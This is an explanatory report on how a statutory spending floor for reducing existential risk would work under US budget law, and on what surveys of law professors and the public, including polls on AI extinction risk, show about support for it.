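# Legally Mandated Budgets for Reducing Existential Risk: Public Support and Preferred Spending

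## What a legally mandated budget for existential risk would be

A legally mandated budget for existential risk is public spending on preventing human extinction or permanent collapse, at a level set by statute. Lowering it would require changing the law or breaking it. No published survey appears to have asked people directly whether they want such a budget, so most of the evidence on public and expert opinion is indirect. Interpreting that evidence requires a fairly exact idea of what the law would do.

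Suppose Congress passed a law saying only that at least 1% of federal spending each fiscal year must go to preventing engineered pandemics, nuclear war and catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI). Recent federal budgets have been roughly $7 trillion, so the minimum would be about $70 billion a year. The law wouldn't specify which programs count toward the 1% or who could make the government spend it.

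### What the money would be for

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic with no survivors would be both an existential and a global catastrophe, but one that killed 800 million people would be only a global catastrophe if trade and schooling returned to normal within a generation.

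Global catastrophic risks lack a "single crisp definition", according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), and only some of these disasters would end in extinction. The legal scholar Bliss (2024), in *Existential Advocacy*, counts irreversible trajectories of human suffering as existential too. Congress chose a narrower meaning in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. Under the Act, existential risk means only the potential for human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

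The narrow meaning excludes catastrophes that people survive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) lists some that would be about as bad as early extinction: a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, or climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. If the invented act used the extinction-only definition, a program to prevent a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would not count toward the 1%.

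A wider definition makes it harder to tell in advance which events qualify. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Even an observer writing just after a totalitarian takeover could not be sure that it met this definition, because they could not know that it would last. Greaves leans toward a definition based on expected value, which depends roughly on how much worse the future looks, on present evidence, if the event happens. That definition may be philosophically right, but it gives a budget official little help in deciding whether a wastewater-monitoring program counts.

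A workable statute would more likely name the threats and ask whether a program's main purpose is to reduce them, though a list can let in spending it wasn't meant to cover. In the 2022 Act, Congress named severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. An earlier Senate text tied the listed threats to extinction or grave harm to global civilization. The enacted wording also covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and if a spending floor used that wording, an agency could plausibly count ordinary work on the power grid. The invented act has a bigger loophole, because the Department of Defense could argue that its nuclear arsenal deters nuclear war, and the government could then meet the whole floor without any new spending.

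### How a mandate differs from a yearly appropriation

Congress normally funds a program in two steps. It first passes an authorization law, which sets up the program and often names an amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains that, for most agency programs, this amount is only guidance for the committees that write the spending bills. Congress then passes an appropriation, which releases money for a stated purpose, usually for one year. Budget lawyers call money from the twelve regular appropriation bills discretionary, and Congress can reduce it the next year by providing less.

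An authorization can look like a mandate without requiring Congress to provide the money. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress authorized an operating budget for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) of 1.1 times the previous year's appropriation, and it repeated the multiplier for two more years, for a compounded rise of 33%. But the provision in the U.S. Code begins "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress could still provide less in later spending bills. If the invented act used the same wording, its 1% would not be binding.

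With mandatory spending, by contrast, Congress usually creates and funds the program in the same law, often for several years or permanently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Funding Mechanisms in the Federal Budget Process, and Selected Examples*. Social Security Disability Insurance is one of its examples. The program then pays out money by formula until Congress changes the law. For the Catastrophe Prevention Act to work this way, it would itself have to appropriate the money for every future year. Most permanent funding of this kind goes to health care and income support, but recent Congresses have also given mandatory funds to the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distinguishing Between Discretionary and Mandatory Spending* (2025). A standing fund for pandemic defense or AI safety would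 therefore not be legally unusual.

A legal mandate mainly makes funding harder to cut. Opponents must assemble a majority to change the law, rather than wait for the next annual bill as they could with a discretionary program. The Tax Policy Center's *What is mandatory and discretionary spending?* warns against exaggerating this difference, since cuts to yearly appropriations can also be unpopular and politically difficult.

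### Four forms of mandate

Drafters could write the obligation as a fixed sum, a share of the budget, a share of national income, or a duty to act without set funding. The table shows how the amounts would change in a recession, when government spending tends to rise while the economy shrinks. In this example, the federal budget grows from $7 trillion to $7.7 trillion and national income falls from $30 trillion to $29.4 trillion. These are illustrative round numbers, not forecasts.

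| Form | Wording | Ordinary year | Recession year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $70 billion a year | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| Share of the budget | 1% of federal spending | $70 billion | $77 billion |
| Share of national income | 0.25% of gross domestic product (GDP) | $75 billion | $73.5 billion |
| Duty without money | "The Secretary shall assess and reduce the risk" | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |

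A fixed sum is the easiest to check, but inflation erodes it. At 3% a year, $70 billion buys about a quarter less after a decade. A share of the government's budget grows with government spending, including increases for wars and pensions. The Treasury knows total spending only after the year has ended, so the law's drafters must choose a forecast and decide whether to correct it later. A share of national income doesn't depend on the size of government. Economists often use this unit, as Charles Jones does in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), but statisticians revise GDP for years afterward.

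The 2022 Act itself is a real example of the duty without money. Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of FEMA, to report within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether that risk will rise or fall in the next ten. Congress also ordered a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test it. These provisions of the U.S. Code specify no sum and give the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. The first report was due in December 2023. The department published it roughly ten months late, about two weeks before Pielke (2024) wrote about it in *Global Existential Risks* in mid-November 2024. The committees awaiting the report could complain or hold hearings,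 but the provisions include no penalty.

### Who could enforce it, and who could undo it

Once Congress has appropriated money, enforcement starts with the executive's obligation to spend it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, sets out the rules in *Impoundment Control Act*. A president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a special message and may then withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session. If Congress does not pass a bill agreeing to the cancellation, the administration must release the money, and the head of GAO may sue if it doesn't.

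This procedure has a gap. If the message arrives with fewer than 45 days left in the fiscal year, the money expires even if Congress does nothing. President Trump used this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025, and in September 2026 he announced another for more than $800 million of domestic spending. GAO called the 2026 withholding illegal, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (2026). The Supreme Court had declined to block the 2025 cancellation, giving weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. By that reasoning, the invented act's money for nuclear diplomacy might be easier to cancel than its money for domestic laboratories. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) concludes that administrations face no consequences for the practice. Drafters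 could make the tactic less effective by letting the money stay available until agencies spend it.

Private lawsuits seem to be a weak fallback for enforcing the mandate. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes appropriations law as "often exempt from judicial review". A pensioner whose check doesn't arrive can point to a personal loss, but the main beneficiaries of an extinction-prevention budget are people not yet born, who, as Bliss observes, cannot advocate for themselves. Under either percentage form, the parties to a lawsuit would also dispute the denominator.

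A later Congress can repeal or amend an ordinary statute, whichever of the four forms it takes, so only a constitutional rule would put the floor out of its reach. Senate procedure may even make the floor easier to repeal than to enact. Unless its sponsors paired the new spending with savings or revenue, the invented act could face an objection that takes three-fifths of senators to waive. The sponsors could avoid some of this difficulty by using reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for budget legislation. But a later Senate could also use reconciliation to cut the program by simple majority, the Congressional Research Service explains, and Congress also changes mandatory programs in its yearly appropriation bills. If the law creates a duty without providing money, Congress can decline to fund the work without repealing anything.

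### What a survey would have to ask

Surveys on this subject tend to conflate three questions: whether government should do more about existential risk, whether the law should require it to, and how much it should spend. Suppose a respondent, Ruth, thinks Washington does far too little about engineered pandemics. She wants government to do more and suggests spending $2 billion a year, but she opposes a statute guaranteeing the money because she wants Congress to be able to move funds in a recession. A pollster who asked only the first question would record her as a likely supporter of the Catastrophe Prevention Act. She would vote against it, and even if she were persuaded to accept a legal minimum, the bill's minimum is 35 times the amount she suggested. Someone else could consistently think present spending is about right and want a law to protect it from cuts.

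Ruth's $2 billion may also reflect scope neglect, the tendency to value preventing a harm at nearly the same amount however many people it would affect. Someone with this tendency might pay $50 to prevent a disaster that kills a thousand people and $55 to prevent one that kills a billion. A budget is supposed to reflect the stakes. If Ruth would name $2 billion both for a pandemic that kills 800 million people and for one that kills everybody, her figure includes nothing extra for extinction, and a legislator can't use it to decide how much larger an existential-risk budget should be than an ordinary disaster budget. Scope neglect doesn't necessarily make her figure too low, since a person can give a similarly high figure for harms of any size. Only an experiment that varies the size of the harm can show how scope neglect affects support.

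A survey could gather direct evidence by asking a question like this: "Should Congress pass a law requiring that a minimum share of federal spending go each year to preventing human extinction or permanent collapse, even in years when Congress would rather spend the money on something else? If so, what share?" Respondents would need to see total and military spending for comparison, and to know that the money must come from taxes, borrowing or other programs. They should name their own figure before seeing anyone else's, because a number in a question pulls answers toward it, an effect called anchoring. The comparison figures could also anchor answers somewhat, so a careful survey would at first show them to only half the sample. It would also give randomly chosen groups different death tolls, and use the same wording for experts and the public.

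The closest studies each leave out part of this. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga et al. (2025) had participants divide a set budget, $100 million in one example, among several disasters. This shows how people would split the money, but not how much they would set aside. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2023) report wide agreement among legal experts and laypeople that the law should protect the long-term future much more than it does now. That principle is the core of legal longtermism, which Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, describes as the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future. The principle doesn't specify an amount of money, so Ruth could endorse it and still vote against the Act.

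## Surveys of law professors and US adults on legal protection for future people

Nearly all the survey evidence for legal longtermism comes from Martínez and Winter, who have asked law professors, American adults and people in ten countries how far the law should protect people who don't exist yet. None of their reported questions appears to mention public spending or a legal minimum for it. Their results can still show whether a bill like the Catastrophe Prevention Act would start with public sympathy or indifference, and whether that sympathy lasts when the questions become more specific.

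A survey on mandated budgets would fit well into their research program, which they call experimental longtermist jurisprudence. It uses surveys and experiments to work out how much legal protection future generations should have and in what form, and a budget is one possible form. *Legal priorities research* (Winter et al., 2021) sets out a broader agenda with four main subjects: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design, and meta-research (research on how to do research). A law fixing a catastrophe budget would belong under institutional design. The agenda reviews earlier work and proposes projects, so it can suggest survey questions but does not supply responses to them.

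The two researchers also had a cause to promote. Winter founded the Legal Priorities Project with other researchers from Harvard, and Martínez helped write its agenda. The idea came from a Harvard Law School student group devoted to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. The project's early funding came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Winter said on the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that the group concentrates on protecting future generations. Such an interest is more likely to affect the questions researchers ask and the conclusions they draw than the averages themselves. Martínez and Winter put their data on American adults in a public repository and published several figures that fit poorly with their conclusions.

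### How American adults rated nine groups

Martínez and Winter (2021) reported the survey of American adults in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 1,069 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, using its criteria for a representative sample. They excluded eight people who failed an attention check, a simple multiplication problem, which left 1,061.

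Respondents rated, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"), how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of each of nine groups and how much it should. The researchers defined welfare broadly, as rights, interests or well-being. They separated people who will live within the next 100 years from people who will live only after that. Because the paper was mainly about AI that can feel pleasure and pain, respondents also rated such systems, assuming that they exist.

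The table gives the average ratings, from the group respondents most wanted to protect to the one they least wanted to. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Change in points | Wanted, as a multiple of now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 61.9 | 93.7 | +31.8 | 1.5 |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | +44.4 | 2.1 |
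| Non-human animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | +32.3 | 1.8 |
| People up to 100 years from now | 34.4 | 70.0 | +35.6 | 2.0 |
| People in other countries | 38.6 | 67.8 | +29.2 | 1.8 |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | +17.6 | 1.4 |
| People more than 100 years from now | 24.9 | 63.0 | +38.2 | 2.5 |
| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | +26.2 | 2.1 |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | −31.7 | 0.6 |

Respondents thought the law gives people in the far future very little protection, and they wanted a large increase, to about the level it now gives people living in the country. Even with that increase, people in the far future would rank seventh of the nine groups, 31 points below the respondents' own compatriots.

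*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that the gap between current and desired protection is larger for people in the far future than for any other group. Among US adults, the far future has the highest ratio of desired to current protection, but the environment has the largest difference in points. The ratio tends to be high for any group whose current protection is rated low. Martínez and Winter found no significant difference between respondents' ratios for sentient AI and the far future, although sentient AI ranked next to last in desired protection. The ratings of current protection are also only respondents' impressions, which the researchers included for comparison and did not intend as a measure of actual legal protection.

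Respondents could give every group 100, so they did not have to lower one group's protection to raise another's. On average, they wanted more protection for every group except corporations. The nine current ratings add up to about 395 points and the nine desired ratings to 618. If only the original 395 points were available and were divided in the proportions respondents wanted, the far future would get 40 points instead of 63. That would still be 15 more than its current rating, but most of the added points would come from corporations, whose rating would fall from 80 to 31.

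A budget is much closer to a fixed quantity than legal protection is, as in the experiment by Elga et al., which used a fixed total. Voters may also care far more about whatever pays for a spending floor than about the legal advantages of corporations.

Averages also don't show how many people want a change. A mean of 63 could come from a population in which nearly everyone answers close to 63, or from one in which 60% answer 89 and 40% answer 24, which is about the level of protection that respondents think exists today. That 40% would want no increase. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor the Act would need to know which population is closer to the truth.

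The questions also did not mention extinction. A respondent thinking of rising seas, nuclear waste or the national debt could want much more protection for people in the 22nd century without having any view on engineered pandemics. Someone worried mainly about the debt might consider $70 billion a year of extra borrowing harmful to future people.

In their paper on American adults, the researchers tested political differences only for sentient AI, where liberals wanted more protection than conservatives did. For the far future, they report in Verfassungsblog that the main pattern appeared among both liberals and conservatives, and they illustrate this with a chart. Both groups therefore want more legal protection for future people, but they may not want the same increase or have the same laws in mind.

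### Support for a right to sue

Respondents were more cautious about giving future people standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. Martínez and Winter asked which groups should have this right in at least some cases. Only 41% accepted or leaned toward standing for people living more than 100 years from now, and 44% for people living within the next 100 years. The figure for corporations was 67%, although respondents wanted less legal protection for corporations than for any of the other eight groups.

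When asked which groups include at least some "persons" for the purposes of legal protection, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned toward including people in the far future. The lack of majority support for standing therefore isn't because most respondents thought these people don't count. Many may have found it odd for someone who doesn't exist to go to court, or wondered who would choose the lawyer. The 59% who didn't favor standing also weren't all opposed to it, since that figure includes answers such as "it depends" and "insufficient knowledge".

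A rating out of 100 and a percentage of respondents are different measures, so the figures of 63 and 41 don't show a fall in support. But the groups ranked considerably differently on the two measures. Respondents wanted more protection for people in the far future than for corporations, yet more of them would give corporations standing to sue. How much protection people think a group deserves is therefore a poor guide to which legal tools they would give it. A spending floor, which government auditors could enforce without anyone suing on behalf of the unborn, might be more or less popular than standing.

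### What law professors think the law can do

The survey of experts covered 516 legal academics at leading universities around the English-speaking world. They answered the same two questions on current and desired protection, with similar results. They wanted about three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought the law provides. In Verfassungsblog, the researchers report that this held across gender, age, country of origin, type of legal training and political views. They don't give the response rate there, which matters because professors who already care about future generations are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

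The professors, but not the public, also judged whether there are feasible, predictable legal mechanisms for influencing the world at least 100 years from now, and 74.5% agreed that there are. For at least 1,000 years from now, 40.9% agreed, which was more than disagreed. Philosophers have questioned influence over such long periods on the grounds that nobody can know what an action's remote effects will be and that those effects may fade away.

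The lower figure weakens the case for an existential-risk budget less than it might seem to. Suppose a law pays for a vaccine program that stops an extinction-level pandemic in 2040. Nobody could predict what life would be like in 3040 as a result, but people would be much more likely to be alive then. A professor might doubt that today's lawmakers can influence property rights or family life a thousand years ahead and still think they can help humanity survive the next twenty years.

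The professors' confidence also varied with the subject. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* gives the shares who thought the law could predictably influence the future, 100 years or more ahead, on seven issues:

| Issue | Share of professors who agreed |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 84% |
| Animal welfare | 78% |
| Space governance | 74% |
| Global poverty | 74% |
| Nuclear war | 66% |
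| Synthetic biology and other biological risks | 65% |
| Artificial intelligence | 56% |

The three threats in the Catastrophe Prevention Act rank lowest. Most professors still thought the law could help with each of them, but they were noticeably more confident about climate change, which already has many statutes and court cases. The ranking may partly reflect how much law existed on each subject at the time. The survey first appeared in 2021, when there was hardly any legislation on advanced AI, and professors might answer differently now.

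Agreement varied similarly among areas of law. It was highest for environmental law, with 86% agreeing for 100 years or more and 55% for 1,000 or more. The figures were 82% and 43% for constitutional law, and 72% and 37% for administrative law, which governs how agencies carry out statutes. An ordinary statute that tells agencies what to spend is probably closest to administrative law, though the professors weren't rating budgets, and many of them may have been thinking of regulations. Their legal training also gives them no particular insight into how likely a catastrophe is or what it would cost to prevent one. The two researchers raised a related doubt about their own survey and suggested asking experienced forecasters about long-run effects instead.

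The professors were more open than the public to standing to sue for future people, but they were asked a different question. They judged whether existing legal doctrine offers a reasonable basis for standing, not whether future people ought to have it. According to the Environmental Law Institute, 68% saw such a basis for people living up to 100 years from now and 51% for people living later, compared with 74% for the environment and 99% for people within the jurisdiction.

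Only a handful of courts have granted standing to future generations, among them the supreme courts of the Philippines and Pakistan. A professor can think an argument reasonable without expecting it to win, so the 51% figure is weak evidence that anyone could sue a government on behalf of people in the far future for spending less than the required minimum.

### The ten-country survey

*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) put the researchers' questions to 2,938 laypeople in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants widely supported raising legal protection for future people above its current level and extending personhood and standing to at least some of the people who will live in the near and far future.

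The result on standing differs from that of the 2021 survey, in which most Americans didn't endorse standing. The other nine countries, the wording, or a change of opinion between the surveys could explain the difference. It suggests that support for specific legal rights is less settled than support for protection in general.

A third result is that, in some scenarios about national and international lawmaking, participants put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive today. These scenarios set the two groups' interests against each other, which the 0–100 ratings did not. But choosing whose interests a lawmaker should favor in a scenario is much easier than accepting a higher tax bill, and the result may depend on what is at stake in each scenario.

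The sample averages about 290 participants per country. If each country had that many, a percentage for any one country would have a margin of error of roughly six points either way, which is good enough to detect broad agreement but not small national differences. The sample also includes nobody from China, India or Russia, whose cooperation any international effort to prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics would need.

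### The claim of a democratic mandate

The two researchers conclude in Verfassungsblog that legal longtermism is "a democratic mandate." They have a reasonable case that the sympathy behind this claim is real, since similar results turned up among professors and laypeople, and later in several countries with different legal traditions. American respondents also cut the rating for corporations by almost a third of the scale, so they weren't raising every rating out of habit. Some may have wanted to look kind, but that alone would hardly explain an increase of 38 points.

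"Democratic mandate" is still too strong a term, because it normally means that voters have chosen a program over its rivals with some idea of what it will cost them. Respondents to the 0–100 questions weren't choosing between programs. Polls on how high a priority governments should give to preventing extinction come somewhat closer, because giving one thing high priority implies giving other things lower priority.

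The ratings also don't match longtermist philosophy very well. Many longtermists hold that people in the far future matter as much as people today and could vastly outnumber them. Someone who applied both ideas to the law would be unlikely to put the far future 31 points below people now living in the country. The American respondents seem to hold a milder view, that the law badly neglects future people but should still protect the country's own citizens first.

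The milder view may be more useful to a democratic government. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley warn that a prominent longtermist argument goes too far because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They say democratic governments therefore can't use it to guide their policy on catastrophes. They base their own case on standard cost-benefit analysis and argue that it doesn't depend on longtermism. If they are right, the Act doesn't need a longtermist mandate. A member of Congress who gives no thought to the far future could vote for it to protect her own constituents from an engineered pandemic.

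People's opinions on this subject may also be easy to change. Researchers who had run experiments on attitudes to extinction concluded in the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) that laypeople's views of how bad it would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about the question. An opponent of the Act could probably weaken support by describing it as money taken from living patients, and a sponsor could probably strengthen support by describing the people the Act would save.

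### From the principle to a law

Lawmakers have often written the principle of protecting future people into law without funding it. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that 81 of 196 national constitutions (41%) mentioned future generations as of 2021. Most of these do so in connection with the environment, and fewer mention future generations on their own.

A commenter on the Verfassungsblog post objected that such provisions are often little more than mission statements, because legislators can't define what would count as failing to secure the future. A spending floor partly avoids this problem, since an auditor can check whether the government spent 1% of its budget on a list of programs even if nobody can say whether the future is secure. But a government could spend the full amount badly and still obey the law.

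The two researchers don't expect agreement on the principle to produce good laws by itself. They name several biases that could interfere, and each would affect a mandated budget differently.

Present bias is the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards relative to later ones. A legislator with this bias may sincerely promise to fund pandemic defense in three years, then spend the money on something more pressing when the time comes. This is probably the best psychological argument for a mandate, which works somewhat like a savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal. The same bias makes the law harder to pass if the cuts or taxes that pay for it begin immediately.

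Another problem is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. It makes spending on pandemics harder to defend ten years after a pandemic than just after one, and a spending floor could maintain funding in the years between. But Congress would probably pass the Act soon after some disaster, and might then lock in a budget that goes mostly to that kind of disaster and neglects threats nobody has yet experienced.

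Their list also includes the conjunction fallacy, the error of thinking a detailed story more likely than a simpler event that includes it. Legislators might find "terrorists use AI to design a virus and release it at an airport" more convincing than "a dangerous virus spreads," although the second covers the first and many other cases. They could then make the list of eligible programs too narrow. The remaining bias is scope insensitivity (also called scope neglect), which could leave the budget far too small for the number of lives at stake.

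The researchers took this list of biases from earlier work in psychology and didn't measure any of them in their surveys. They recommend designing laws and institutions to allow for these biases, but they have no estimate of how many people who support the principle would oppose a bill because of each one.

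## Polls on how much priority governments should give to preventing extinction

People who want the law to protect future generations may still care more about hospitals and pensions than about preventing extinction. Pollsters rarely ask people to choose between these priorities. They usually ask about one danger at a time, most often AI, and large majorities say the government should do more about it.

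### A 2018 survey on extinction and government

The survey that asked most directly about priority is small and fairly old. An intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism ran it on 24 July 2018 and described it in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. The participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. The author excluded anyone who entered a probability above 100%, which left 395 people.

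Participants typed in their estimates of the chance that humans would go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. The median estimates were 1%, 5% and 20%. The means were higher, at 8%, 16% and 29%, because a minority gave very high estimates, including 13% who put the 100-year risk at 50% or more.

They then used a slider from 0 (the government devotes no resources to preventing extinction) to 10 (it is the government's number one priority) to rate how much the government prioritizes the problem and how much it should. The median was 2.5 for what the government does and 6.2 for what it should do.

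The gap of 3.7 points doesn't necessarily mean that respondents wanted a much bigger budget, because the bottom of the scale is about resources and the top is about priority. The author acknowledged that this mixes up two questions. Some people interviewed separately had said that preventing extinction might deserve to be a strategic priority without getting a large share of the budget. For instance, a president could make arms control talks with Russia his top priority and spend very little on them. A score of 6.2 also can't be converted into dollars, since hardly anyone who chose it can have meant 62% of federal spending.

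People's estimates of extinction risk were only weakly correlated with the priority they wanted governments to give to preventing it. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.19, which means the estimates account for less than 4% of the variation in desired priority. If the true relationship is that weak, convincing voters that extinction is more likely would do little to raise the budget they want. The relationship may be somewhat stronger, because people's probability estimates are very unreliable. When Spencer Greenberg earlier asked separate Mechanical Turk samples of more than 200 people an identically worded question about the next 50 years, the median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in another.

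The 395 participants don't represent the American public either. They volunteered through one website, women outnumbered men by about three to two, and 55% had at least a bachelor's degree. The reported counts of women and men add up to 405, ten more than the stated sample. In their feedback, 49 people said they rarely or never think about human extinction, so the ratings probably reflect first reactions. A commenter on the post suspected that questions about education or healthcare would produce a similar gap, because people want more things prioritized than is realistically possible, and the author had no such comparison to rule this out.

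### AI extinction risk as a "global priority"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with the statement.

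*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares two surveys that used the statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which surveys the public on AI policy. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a survey by the Harvard Undergraduate Association. The difference is too large to be sampling error, but the surveys were of very different people, a year apart.

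Kestin and Soares added a third group in March 2026, the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards. People who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical voters, so these figures are weak evidence of national opinion.

The statement compares AI only with other catastrophes. A voter who wants the government to spend almost nothing on pandemics, nuclear war or AI could still agree with it. The 70% figure therefore gives some support for including AI in the Catastrophe Prevention Act's list of threats, but very little for the Act's 1%.

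### National polls in 2025 and 2026

In recent polls, many Americans said they were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico in mid-September. In that survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. Of the respondents, 48% favored pausing AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted development to continue.

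The timing may have raised these numbers, because Public First was interviewing people while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines. A few days later, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

Concern about AI ending humanity has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now. A spending floor has to survive changes of control in Congress, so its sponsors should probably worry about this trend even though total concern has grown.

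Most Americans also say the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 68% of respondents said so, as did 58% of Republicans. The survey used a probability-based panel, which generally gives more reliable national estimates than a website where anyone can sign up.

In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults said they would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

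For many people, though, slower development is not much of a sacrifice. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64% said AI is moving too fast. Someone with that view could happily accept Gallup's tradeoff and still refuse to pay higher taxes for AI safety.

### Polls that come close to public money

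Taxpayers would pay for a mandated budget, whereas companies pay much of the cost of complying with a regulation. None of the polls above asked about costs to taxpayers. The AI Policy Institute has come closer by asking about a government office that tests AI.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels that people choose to join. One question asked whether to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent by law. CAISI is a federal office that evaluates AI systems for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. Respondents learned that it exists only by executive action, so a future administration could weaken or eliminate it, and they read a short argument for and against making it permanent. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 64% supported making it permanent and 17% were opposed. Support was almost the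 same among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (66%).

This is the closest of these polls to a question about a mandate, because respondents had to decide whether today's Congress should bind later administrations, and most said it should. But authorization doesn't guarantee funding, so Congress could still give CAISI only enough money for ten employees. Ruth, who wants more spending on engineered pandemics but opposes a guaranteed minimum, could support the CAISI bill without changing her mind about the Act.

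An earlier poll suggests that support can shrink as a proposal grows. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll of 1,228 respondents (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025), 56% supported a law authorizing the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and 12% opposed it. The next question described a bill that would also set up testing facilities and prize competitions, share datasets and promote international collaboration, and 47% supported it. The question did not state a cost, so some respondents may have guessed that the extra work would be expensive, and others may have disliked one of the additions.

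The same poll did describe the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as "strapped for federal funding", and it proposed a foundation that could raise private and charitable money for the agency. Of the respondents, 43% supported the foundation, 18% opposed it, and 39% weren't sure. They couldn't choose more funding from Congress instead, so the poll doesn't show whether they would have preferred that.

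### What people name without a list

Listing possible causes of extinction in a poll can also suggest answers that people would not have thought of themselves. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, avoided this by asking people to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. They used an AI model to sort the answers into categories, then checked the results by hand.

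The table compares their results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British respondents picked up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Elsey and Moss point out that nearly everyone in their survey named three causes, while people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked about two on average from a list. That should have lowered all of YouGov's percentages, yet its figure for AI was almost twice as high as theirs. Perhaps people rarely think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once somebody suggests it. Elsey and Moss also wonder whether some people do think of it but are embarrassed to write it down.

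Climate change is the danger people mention most in this survey, and it also came first when law professors judged which problems the law could influence. The Act doesn't cover it, so a British version would omit it too. But the answers can't show how likely people think any of the causes is, because someone who considers extinction practically impossible can still name three causes when asked.

AI may rank higher today, at least in the United States. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of these dangers, has asked Americans a similar open question four times. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, then 15%, and most recently 24%. The latest sample had only 300 people, and the group calls its method rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

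### Approval and salience

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that AI regulation has broad approval but low salience (how important people think an issue is compared with others). They draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

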